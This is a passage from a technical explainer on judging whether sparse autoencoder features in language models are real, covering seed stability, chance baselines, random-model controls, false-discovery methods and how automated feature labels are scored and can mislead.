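The researchers took one SAE as the reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing by 95 gives the feature's estimated reappearance probability:

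$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(w_i, w_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The average was about 0.75, but most features were close to one extreme or the other. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. About half of the features were stable, and 8–10% were unstable, depending on the comparison.

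The share of unstable features fell as training text grew from 10 million tokens, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion. Even the smallest of these runs used 50 times as much text as the Expander SAE, so the results can't show how unstable that SAE's features are.

The effect of dictionary size varied. The table shows the unstable share in some of the settings tested.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
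|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found less agreement between seeds. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of features were shared, and 30% were in a pair of larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B.

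Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of these may not be unstable in the stricter sense used for GPT-2, because a feature with a 10% chance of reappearing in any other SAE would still be missing from all eight 43% of the time. The studies also used different models, parts of the model and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

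Across the studies, longer training makes features more reproducible and a larger $k$ makes them less so. In GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, because it tends to change in the opposite direction, increasing with longer training and decreasing with a larger $k$.

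A feature that is stable across seeds may still be a mixture. A low $k$ encourages mixing whatever the seed, so different runs can arrive at the same mixture. In the hedging example, the error has a single minimum, at a mixed feature, so retraining would reproduce that feature. Seed tests are good at detecting flaws caused by initialisation, but much worse at detecting those that the training objective favours.

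### Unstable features are mostly narrow

In GPT-2, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By word count, the labels for unstable features lean more towards surface triggers. "Substring" appears in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time in a balanced test of 100 features.

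Given these figures, instability is a poor substitute for diffuseness. A feature that fires only on words beginning with "Tor" follows an obvious rule and has low token entropy, even if no other SAE learns it. A stable feature for a grammatical construction might fire on hundreds of different words.

The word counts leave out features whose labels poorly predicted when they fired. This probably removed between a fifth and just over a third of the unstable features, including any that no label could explain. The token entropies don't depend on the labels, and they also show a large group of narrow unstable features, so the pattern seems sound. But the study can't show how many incoherent features are unstable.

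Some of the unstable features also look like mixtures of unrelated patterns. One has a label about words that start with "Rum", "mist" and "of", and another combines "batch" with fragments such as "Dow". These features may still fire on only a few tokens, so a check for high entropy would miss them. A short label that lists the parts could also hide the problem.

Paulo and Belrose report that some unmatched features fire more often than features found in all nine SAEs. These may be better candidates for being both diffuse and unstable, although a feature that fires often doesn't necessarily fire on unrelated tokens.

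### Unstable features have less effect

The researchers compared the importance of stable and unstable features in GPT-2 by removing random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction. For every $N$ stable features, they removed $4N$ unstable ones, because unstable features fire more weakly and less often. They repeated this ten times for each value of $N$, measuring how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations and how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token.

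Removing $4N$ unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and raised prediction loss only modestly, while removing $N$ stable features did much more damage. Unstable features fire about 40% as often as stable ones, so removing about $2.4N$ of them would have compensated for the difference in firing rate. The small effect is more convincing because the test removed $4N$.

The averages don't show that every unstable feature is useless. In another experiment, the researchers built new SAEs from features that had reappeared in several runs and trained these SAEs briefly. Some of the features shifted towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction. Dismissing a particular feature therefore requires the ablations described earlier.

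### The same region with different features

Unstable features may come from different ways of dividing the same part of activation space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this by treating all the unstable features in an SAE as a group. The paper measures how many dimensions their decoder directions occupy with effective rank. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, and $q_i$ is each one's share of their total, then

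$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right)$$

Effective rank applies the same idea as the effective number of tokens, but to dimensions. For groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450–500, or 0.59–0.65 times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. Stable features had an effective rank of roughly 620, or 0.80–0.81 times the 768 dimensions.

The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features in other SAEs well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on an SAE trained with a different seed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 0.73, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. So unstable features tend to occupy a similar region in each run, even though the individual features differ.

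A region with 450 effective dimensions is still large. A fixed subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of a random direction's squared length. Showing that a particular unstable feature lies in the shared region is therefore weak evidence of what it represents. A close fit to the span of just three or four features from another run would be much stronger.

The paper also tested the idea on synthetic 32-dimensional activations. Of the 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs still recovered the shared region more consistently than chance, so low-dimensional structure can produce individually unstable features.

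Rotation within the plane can't explain this result on its own. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced features would be enough to match any direction in the plane. If each SAE had learned 20 features spread around the plane, nearly all would have matched. The learned features must have clustered in a few directions or pointed partly out of the plane. The paper doesn't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

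### What retraining says about a diffuse feature

A diffuse feature that appears in most training runs is unlikely to result from chance in the starting weights. It may follow a rule that nobody has found, or have a function that is easier to describe by its effect on the output. But it could also be a mixture that the training settings encourage, so the next step is to change the dictionary size and $k$. If the same feature still appears after those changes and ablating it has a regular effect, it is much more likely to reflect a real computation.

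If a diffuse feature has no match in five retrained SAEs, its probability of reappearing could still be as high as 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. With no match in ten, the limit is 26%, and it falls below 5% only after 59 runs without a match. A feature is probably an artefact if it stays missing after many runs, has no counterpart in a small subspace and has no more effect than the controls. Until all three are established, "did not reappear in five runs" is more accurate than "unstable".

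If another training run recovers the subspace but not the feature itself, the individual feature may be the wrong thing to label. A researcher can test for this by finding the three closest features in the other run and calculating how much of the original feature's squared length lies in their span. In the example with three concepts, the share is 100%. In 512 dimensions, three fixed random directions would capture about 0.6% of another random direction's squared length, but choosing the closest three from 4,096 raises this to about 6%. Real features aren't randomly oriented, so repeating the calculation for other features in the same SAE gives a better baseline.

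The firing patterns should agree with the geometry. If the diffuse feature nearly always fires when one of those three features does, and each of the three has a clear meaning, their labels can explain the mixture. A label such as "file paths, variable names or dates" would then describe three patterns that the original SAE had joined, and the record should name the SAE that separated them. If the three features are just as hard to interpret, the result only shows that different runs represent the same region in different ways.

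### How to retrain for features 3248 and 3045

Decoder cosines are unsuitable for comparing Expander SAEs with different random coordinates. The best of 4,096 candidates would typically share only seven or eight of a feature's 30 coordinates, so if the weights were equal in size, the cosine could reach only about 0.27. Almost every feature would count as unstable at the 0.7 threshold, whatever it represented.

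Features from different runs are better matched by the tokens on which they fire, as Mendoza-Smith does when comparing Expander and ordinary SAEs. Keeping the same coordinates in every run wouldn't be enough to match them, since a concept could end up in a feature with a different set of coordinates. Comparing tokens can also show that a feature is a mixture, if several features in another run each account for part of its firings.

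The amount of training text is the best setting to change first, because 200,000 tokens may be too few for any of the other comparisons to be reliable. Ten million tokens would match the smallest GPT-2 run and should be practical for a model as small as Pythia-70M. A researcher could train ten SAEs on that much text, keep the other settings fixed, and look for features that fire on the same tokens as 3248 and 3045. The researcher could then remove the 30-coordinate limit, and after that try dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 features and several values of $k$.

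For feature 3045, the most informative result would be a split into separate features, such as one for underscores in variable names and another for full stops in method calls. That would support the guess about code and show that the original feature had combined two patterns. There is no similar guess for feature 3248, so the researcher would need to group its firings by which features in the new SAEs fire on the same tokens. If no small group of features accounts for most of 3248's firings in any run, there is little reason to think that it is a simple mixture of a few nameable patterns.

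## Comparing the feature with chance and with an untrained model

Mendoza-Smith reports that the two incoherent features fire at a steady rate. The ratio between the rates in two halves of the data is 0.995 for feature 3248 and 0.970 for feature 3045. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit that fires completely at random would have a ratio nearly as high.

If a unit fires at random on 1% of tokens and each half of the data has 64,000 tokens, it should fire about 640 times in each half, with a standard deviation of about 25. The two counts will typically differ by about 28, so the smaller divided by the larger averages about 0.96. Roughly 40% of such units would have a ratio of at least 0.970, and 8% would have one of at least 0.995.

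The score also depends heavily on how often the unit fires. For a rare unit that fires $N$ times, chance alone gives an average ratio of about $1 - 1.6/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.84 for 100 firings and 0.95 for 1,000. A unit that fires at random on 30% of 128,000 tokens would average 0.993.

This explains why feature 1587 has the lowest ratio printed in the appendix, 0.847, even though it can plausibly be read as a detector of "of" phrases. Its three most common targets account for only 101 firings, and a ratio that low is unsurprising with so few. A coherent feature can even have a lower ratio than a random unit. For example, if a feature fires only on legal text, and six of ten equally long legal documents are in one half of the data and four in the other, its ratio will be about 0.67.

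If the halves are the same length, feature 3248 must have fired at least 363 times, because smaller counts can't produce a ratio that rounds to 0.995. Under the Zipf approximation used earlier, 363 random positions would have a token entropy of about 7.3 bits, well above the feature's 6.62. So feature 3248 probably favours some tokens, provided that the ratio and the entropy come from the same sample. They may not, because if the dashboards cover only about 7,000 tokens, the feature would have to fire on 5% of them, which is a lot for a novel feature.

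### Checking the pattern as well as the rate

A better split-half test checks whether the feature favours the same tokens in both halves, after allowing for how common each token is. Without this correction, even the tokens a random unit fires on most often would match, because full stops and "the" are common in both halves of any text.

One way to compare a feature with chance is to split the data by document, choose tokens using the first half, and test them on the second. In the first half, the researcher divides each reasonably common token's share of the feature's firings by its share of the text, then picks the 20 tokens with the highest ratios. If those tokens make up 2% of the text in the second half, a unit that fires at random 640 times there should fire on them about 13 times, give or take 4. A feature that fires on them 96 times out of 640 does so far more often than chance would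 explain.

Shifting every firing along the text by the same random number of tokens gives a more reliable estimate of the range expected by chance. The shift keeps the number of firings and the gaps between them, but breaks their connection to particular tokens. The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of 20 tokens, on perhaps 1,000 shifted copies. Shifting the firings together preserves the bursts in which they often occur. Scattering them individually would be simpler, but would lose those bursts and make the range too narrow.

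Mendoza-Smith's code also measures how stable token frequencies are across halves. The appendix reports only that these results follow the same pattern as the others and gives no figures for individual features.

The test works equally well with preceding tokens or document types in place of target tokens. It can rule out firings that have nothing to do with the text, but a feature can pass without being better than an arbitrary direction in activation space. A feature's activation is a fixed function of the text, so even a random direction will respond to some tokens more than others, and will do so in both halves. Researchers therefore also have to compare the feature with other SAEs, including some with random parts.

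### What an overlap of 0.09 means

The overlap figures quoted so far are values of the Jaccard index. For two features that fire on the sets of tokens $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The best matches for features 3248 and 3045 have low values, 0.091 and 0.089, but the index penalises differences in firing rate as well as disagreements about where to fire. Three very different situations would all give 0.091:

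| Firing rate of the ordinary feature | Share of 3248's firings it covers | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| same as 3248 | 17% | 0.091 |
| 3 times as high | 33% | 0.091 |
| 11 times as high | 100% | 0.091 |

In the last case, feature 3248 would fire only where a broader ordinary feature also fires, and the broader feature's label might largely explain feature 3248. Reporting coverage alongside the Jaccard index would therefore help. Coverage needs its own correction, since a feature that fires on half of all tokens will cover about half of any other feature's firings by chance.

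Both features count as novel because their best overlap is below 0.1. To see how much novelty comes from rarity alone, Mendoza-Smith runs the same test on 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, matched in size to the set the feature fires on. A second baseline compares two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds.

| What the test compares with an ordinary SAE | Share with best overlap below 0.1 |
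|---|---|
| Random sets matched to features at d = 7 | 97% |
| Expander features, d = 7 | 85% |
| Expander features, d = 50 | 68% |
| Random sets matched to features at d = 200 | 100% |
| Expander features, d = 200 | 60% |
| Features of another ordinary SAE | 68% |

Nearly all the random sets count as novel, as one would expect of noise, because their overlap with any feature rarely reaches the threshold of 0.1. If a random set covers a share $r$ of all tokens, its expected overlap with any feature is at most about $r$. A set covering 1% of tokens will therefore score around 0.01 or less, and only sets covering more than a tenth of the text are likely to reach 0.1.

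According to the main text, novelty at $d$ = 7 is well above both the random sets and the seed baseline. In the appendix, however, it is 85%, which is below the 97% for random sets. This is a better result for the Expander SAE, because its features overlap with ordinary ones more than random sets do.

The paper also gives three figures for novelty at $d$ = 7: 81%, 84% (3,424 of 4,096 features) and 85%. The 85% figure is the right one to compare with the random sets, because both come from the same analysis. In the dictionary with $d$ = 30, which contains the two incoherent features, 2,903 of 4,096 features (71%) are novel.

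That is barely more than the 68% for two ordinary SAEs, so changing the seed alone would leave most features without a match. The comparison is a little unfair to the Expander SAE because its features could apparently match those in any of several ordinary SAEs, while the seed baseline used only one pair.

An overlap of 0.09 shows that none of the ordinary SAEs contains a near-copy of the feature. If the feature fires on about 1% of tokens, the overlap is also much higher than chance would produce. But it is very weak evidence about coherence. Feature 1587 has the same best overlap as feature 3248, to three decimal places, and the contraction feature, 1834, has a lower one.

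### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another way to test a feature is to check whether an SAE would find something similar in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its current title makes the narrower claim that automated metrics do not distinguish trained and random models.

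All the SAEs used the TopK rule, and most had 32 active features per token and were trained on 100 million tokens. For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features and then used them to judge which marked tokens the features fired on. The table summarises the versions and main results for the largest model.

| Version of the model | What is random | Label scores | Token entropy |
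|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | nothing | well above chance | rises with depth |
| Re-randomised | the weights, with or without the token embeddings | similar to the trained model | low |
| Step 0 | everything, as it was before training | similar to the trained model | low |
| Noise control | a fresh input vector each time a token appears | near chance | high throughout |

A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. This is less of a concern for Pythia-70M, the source of the two incoherent features, because label scores were noticeably lower for the randomised versions of small models. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference between the trained and randomised versions of a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

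A random model can have features that people can label, probably because the text has structure before the model processes it. Suppose a token's input vector is $Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which has the same sparse list with new directions, and an SAE can still recover it. Real models also have nonlinear steps, but toy experiments in the paper suggest that random networks can preserve this sparse structure, or even add to it. The paper does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

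The entropy results are more relevant to diffuse features. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth only in the trained model, which may reflect abstraction. But entropy was also high in the noise control, where the same token gets a different vector each time, so features have nothing consistent to respond to.

High entropy can come from learned abstraction or from noise, and entropy alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Label scores separate the two cases on average, since labels worked for the trained model and failed for the control. An incoherent feature has high entropy and no working label, like a typical feature from the noise control. This is a reason to suspect that the feature reflects noise, but a learned pattern that nobody has managed to describe would have the same two properties.

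The most direct test for features 3248 and 3045 would be to train the same kind of Expander SAE on a randomised Pythia-70M and on the noise control, then apply the same category rules. If the trained model's SAE has no more incoherent features than the other two SAEs, we don't need to appeal to what the model learned to explain why such features exist. A researcher could also run the trained and randomised versions on the same text and look for a feature in the randomised version that fires on the same tokens as 3248. A close match would suggest that 3248 reflects the input text. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence, because untrained models mostly produce narrow features and 3248 is diffuse.

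### SAEs with random parts

The opposite approach is to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three baselines. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values. The second lets each decoder direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder directions at random values, so training adjusts only the decoder and the firing thresholds.

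The table shows results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active features per token. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures how well changing the features alters one fact without disturbing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
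| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. This somewhat overstates the baselines' performance, because the headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across all models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the other 19 are weak evidence that the scores are equal. Still, the baselines score far higher than they should if these measures could establish that features are real.

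Label scores were also close, at 0.88 for the nearly fixed decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But labels describe where a feature fires, and this baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its high score isn't very surprising. The decoder is also less fixed than its name suggests, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change.

The fixed encoder is the most useful comparison for an incoherent feature, because its features fire according to random directions. About 30% of them had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5, so a random direction can look meaningful. If feature 3248 does no better than a typical fixed-encoder feature on the same tests, there is no sign that the SAE's training gave it a meaning.

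Some features in a fully trained SAE may still be close to their random starting directions. In one run, Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions were still close to their initial values after 10% of training, although the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that SAEs get much of their accuracy from small adjustments to random directions. You can check this in the Expander SAE by saving the initial weights and computing each feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction. The encoder and decoder share weights, so a feature that has barely moved also has a nearly random rule for firing. Features that the training procedure reset because they rarely fired need to be compared with their reset directions instead.

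Experiments on synthetic data show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK, which the Expander SAE uses, lost this advantage on real activations, where its frozen baselines again came close to the fully trained version.

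Tests also need examples that should pass. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates benchmarks on synthetic data using several deliberately damaged SAEs, including one with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the features. It also uses a perfect SAE with the true directions and activations. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones.

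Before concluding that feature 3248 has no pattern, a researcher should run the same search on feature 2909, without revealing that 2909 marks the start of a passage. If the search doesn't find that rule, its failure to find one for 3248 is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Testing many features at once

Features that pass by chance are also a problem when a researcher tests a whole dictionary. At a 5% threshold, about 205 of 4,096 features could pass even if none has a real pattern. If 600 pass, up to about a third of them might have passed by chance. The false discovery rate is this share averaged over repetitions of the study. For tests that produce a p-value, such as the shuffle test, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a chosen level.

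Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method, called Model-X knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of every feature, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features as the original. The copies don't use the labels that the researcher wants to predict, so they can't contain any extra information about them. A single classifier then receives both the originals and the copies. For each feature $j$, with coefficient $\beta_j$ for the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ for the copy, the score is

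$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useful feature should have a large positive score. A useless one is equally likely to score above or below zero, because the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to luck. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

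$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to an ordinary SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the same layer that Mendoza-Smith studied. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using only the 512 most active features. With $q$ = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25%) passed. Under the formula, this means that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below.

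The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that. The method limits how many useless features pass, but any number of useful ones could fail. A feature can fail because other features already supply the same information. A feature that responds perfectly to Python code should also fail, since film reviews contain no code.

An incoherent feature can also pass the test. For example, a feature that fires on "terrible", closing brackets and the digit 2 would fire mostly on "terrible" in film reviews, so it would predict sentiment quite well even though the tokens it fires on are unrelated. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't show what a feature represents or whether the model uses it.

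The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. It assumes that the copies imitate the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian, while SAE features are usually zero on most tokens and rarely negative. The reported results come from one random seed, and the classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the rejected features' average absolute score, but the method selects features for their high scores, so this ratio is not independent confirmation.

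Knockoffs could still help with feature 3045 if the task were to tell code from prose. If the feature passed, that would suggest it carries information about code that the other features in the analysis lack. It wouldn't show that "code" is a good label, because the feature might respond to only one kind of code, or to other things as well.

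## Writing and scoring the label

Most SAE features are labeled by a language model, because tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand. A program collects activating examples, an explainer model writes a label from them, and a scorer model tests how well the label predicts where the feature fires. This works well enough for a feature with a clear theme, but a diffuse feature can easily end up with a label that sounds reasonable and gives little idea of when the feature fires.

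### From examples to a score

Writing a label starts with choosing examples of the feature firing. DECODE, Kim and colleagues' system for checking automatic labels, divides a feature's firings into four bands of activation strength and takes five examples from each. An explainer's prompt typically contains the examples, with the target tokens marked, and an instruction to say what they have in common.

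DECODE then tests the label with three scores developed by Paulo and colleagues. Each runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would give 0.5. For the detection score, the scorer reads whole passages, only some of which activate the feature, and picks out those that fit the label. For the fuzzing score, every passage activates the feature and has some tokens marked. The marks are on the target tokens in some passages and on random tokens in others, and the scorer judges which passages are marked correctly.

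The embedding score doesn't require a scorer. A separate model turns the label and passages into vectors, and the score is the probability that a passage where the feature fires is closer to the label than one where it doesn't.

Detection mostly tests whether the label describes the right kind of text, while fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens. Kim and colleagues interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign that the explainer found the context but missed a pattern in the tokens, but a diffuse feature may have no such pattern.

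### Why there is nearly always a label

Asking in the prompt what 20 passages have in common implies that they share something, and even unrelated passages usually share some theme by coincidence.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined automatic labels for public SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. It lists six features that fire on more than 90% of tokens, and most of these features have labels for quite specific subjects. One, labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", fires on 96.67% of tokens. This label is useless for predicting where the feature fires, though the feature's strongest examples may well come from texts about the climate.

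This mistake would be hard to catch with a detection score, which needs passages where the feature doesn't fire. If firings were independent, a feature that fires on 96.67% of tokens would be inactive throughout only about one in 24 million five-token passages. Checking the firing rate before asking for a label is much simpler.

Letting the model decline to name a concept helps less than one might hope. In Mendoza-Smith's coherence test, the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, had this option. They rated 75 dashboards, 25 from each of three SAEs, without seeing which SAE a feature came from. The mix of rare and common features was the same for each SAE.

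| SAE | Mean coherence (1 to 5) | 95% interval | Features given a concept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.59 | 3.21–3.96 | 100% |
| Expander, d = 200 | 3.72 | 3.34–4.06 | 96% |
| Expander, d = 7 | 2.83 | 2.43–3.27 | 84% |

At $d$ = 7, 21 of the 25 features got a label despite the low average rating. Those 21 averaged at most 3.2, barely above the middle of the scale, even if the other four all got the lowest possible rating. Someone who saw only the labels would not know that the judges gave many of these features middling ratings.

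The two judges ranked the features in a similar order (their ratings had a correlation of 0.74), but two language models may share a tendency to see themes where there are none. Each judge rated each dashboard three times at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the repeats add little independent evidence. Including some dashboards of randomly chosen passages would be a better check. If the judges labelled 60% of those, it would be much less impressive that they labelled 84% of the real ones.

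The test also didn't check whether the proposed labels predicted anything. It didn't include features 3248 and 3045, which come from the dictionary with $d$ = 30.

### How a vague label gets a good score

Suppose an explainer labels a feature "code and punctuation", and a more careful researcher suggests "full stop in a method call". The table gives invented counts of the passages a scorer would judge to fit each label.

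| Passages | Fit "code and punctuation" | Fit "full stop in a method call" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (100) | 90 | 70 |
| Feature silent, random text (100) | 10 | 1 |
| Feature silent, code (100) | 85 | 10 |

When the silent passages are random text, the vague label gets 180 of 200 passages right, for a detection score of 0.90. The narrower label scores only 0.85 because it misses more of the passages that activate the feature. When the silent passages are code, the vague label falls to 0.53, while the narrower one scores 0.80. A pipeline that compares activating examples only with random text would therefore choose the worse label.

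Even with random text, a score of 0.90 overstates how well the label predicts firing if the feature is rare, because the test uses equal numbers of firing and silent passages. If the feature fired in only 5% of passages, just 32% of those that fit the vague label would activate it.

In fuzzing, the scorer can't use the easy clue, because every passage in the test activates the feature. Suppose 60% of the feature's target tokens are punctuation, and so are 40% of the other tokens in the same passages. A scorer that accepts all the marks on punctuation and rejects the rest would score 0.60. Averaging that with the detection score gives a respectable 0.75, which hides the low fuzzing score, so it is better to report the two separately.

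*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Neuronpedia, a public site with labels for many SAEs, had labelled one feature of Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax and web development. The paper prints a text written from that label, about a button on a web page, which didn't activate the feature at all. A text written from a label about the Dart programming language activated it at 136, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 81. The Dart text contains several technical terms in one sentence, so we can't tell which of them the feature responds to. Still, the label "code-like" for feature 3045 could be wrong in the same way.

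The coffee and coffin example in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper shows that a specific label can have the same problem. A feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" and similar words instead of "coffin", so a label based on the token "coff" fits both the feature's firing and its effect. Testing the label on random text would rarely reveal the mistake, because the word "coffin" is rare.

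A diffuse feature may be responding to spelling, which is worth checking before giving up on a label. "Coffee" and "coffin" seem unrelated in meaning, but both start with "coff". Another feature that Ronge and colleagues describe activates on "Morocco", "morsel" and "morals", which all start with "mor".

A label should also distinguish its feature from others in the dictionary. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related features from one layer and wrote ten terms to suit each label. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response on only two of the five lists. The lists are short and the researchers picked the features by hand, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

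A useful baseline is to score labels borrowed from other features on the same examples. If "code and punctuation" scores no higher on feature 3045 than the labels of 20 other features that fire in code, it describes nothing specific to feature 3045.

### How DECODE sorts the failures

A label can score low because the feature has no pattern or because the explainer missed the pattern. In DECODE, a person decides which is the case. Kim and colleagues applied it to an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each labelled every feature, and each label received three scores, for a total of nine per feature. Llama was also the scorer, which might bias the scores towards its own labels.

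DECODE also measures how much the explainers agree, by splitting their labels into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. When each of the three explainers writes one phrase, the consensus is 1 if all three phrases match, 1/3 if only two match, and 0 if none do.

The user works in three stages. First, they compare pairs of features with similar decoder directions and look for splits that make no sense. Next, they check whether the labels match the examples. Finally, they examine why some features' labels failed. At each stage, the user labels a few dozen cases and a classifier extends those judgments to the rest.

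Three researchers with experience in interpretability each completed the process in about two hours. The table shows how they divided the 16,384 features, including those the classifier labelled.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Well-explained | the labels match the examples | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
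| Missed syntax | the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation | the examples have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

"Incoherent splitting" is a different problem from an incoherent feature. In one pair, a feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features had good labels. The category closest to "incoherent" is noisy activation, and all three experts put over 40% of the dictionary in that category.

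The first expert assigned only 16 of their 7,123 noisy features by hand. The classifier assigned the rest using 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the feature's scores, the explainers' agreement and the feature's activations. So for nearly all of these features, "noisy" means that their statistics resemble those of a few features that a person judged to be noisy.

Kim and colleagues checked the results on the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One author chose a reference category for each feature, with the help of reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' manual labels scored 0.60–0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. The reference features include many deliberately difficult cases, so the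 classifier would probably score higher on the whole dictionary.

The manual labels do support the broader conclusion that noisy activation was the most common failure. Of the features that each expert judged to have failed for one of the last three reasons in the table, 69% to 81% were noisy. But the experts didn't inspect a random sample, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the share across the whole dictionary.

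A baseline that used only automatic scores with fixed thresholds found just 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. Its default threshold for a good label was an average score of 0.35. If that average uses the same scale as the separate scores, the baseline accepted labels that did worse than guessing, and a stricter threshold would have caught more of the noisy features. The experts found 67–87% of the noisy features, but they also rejected many labels that were rated good in the reference.

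### Noisy activation or missed context?

In DECODE, a feature counts as noisy if its examples have no visible pattern and the explainers disagree. It counts as missed context if the user sees a topic, domain or tone in the examples that no label mentions. The explainers have failed in both cases, so the distinction mostly depends on whether the user notices a pattern in the examples.

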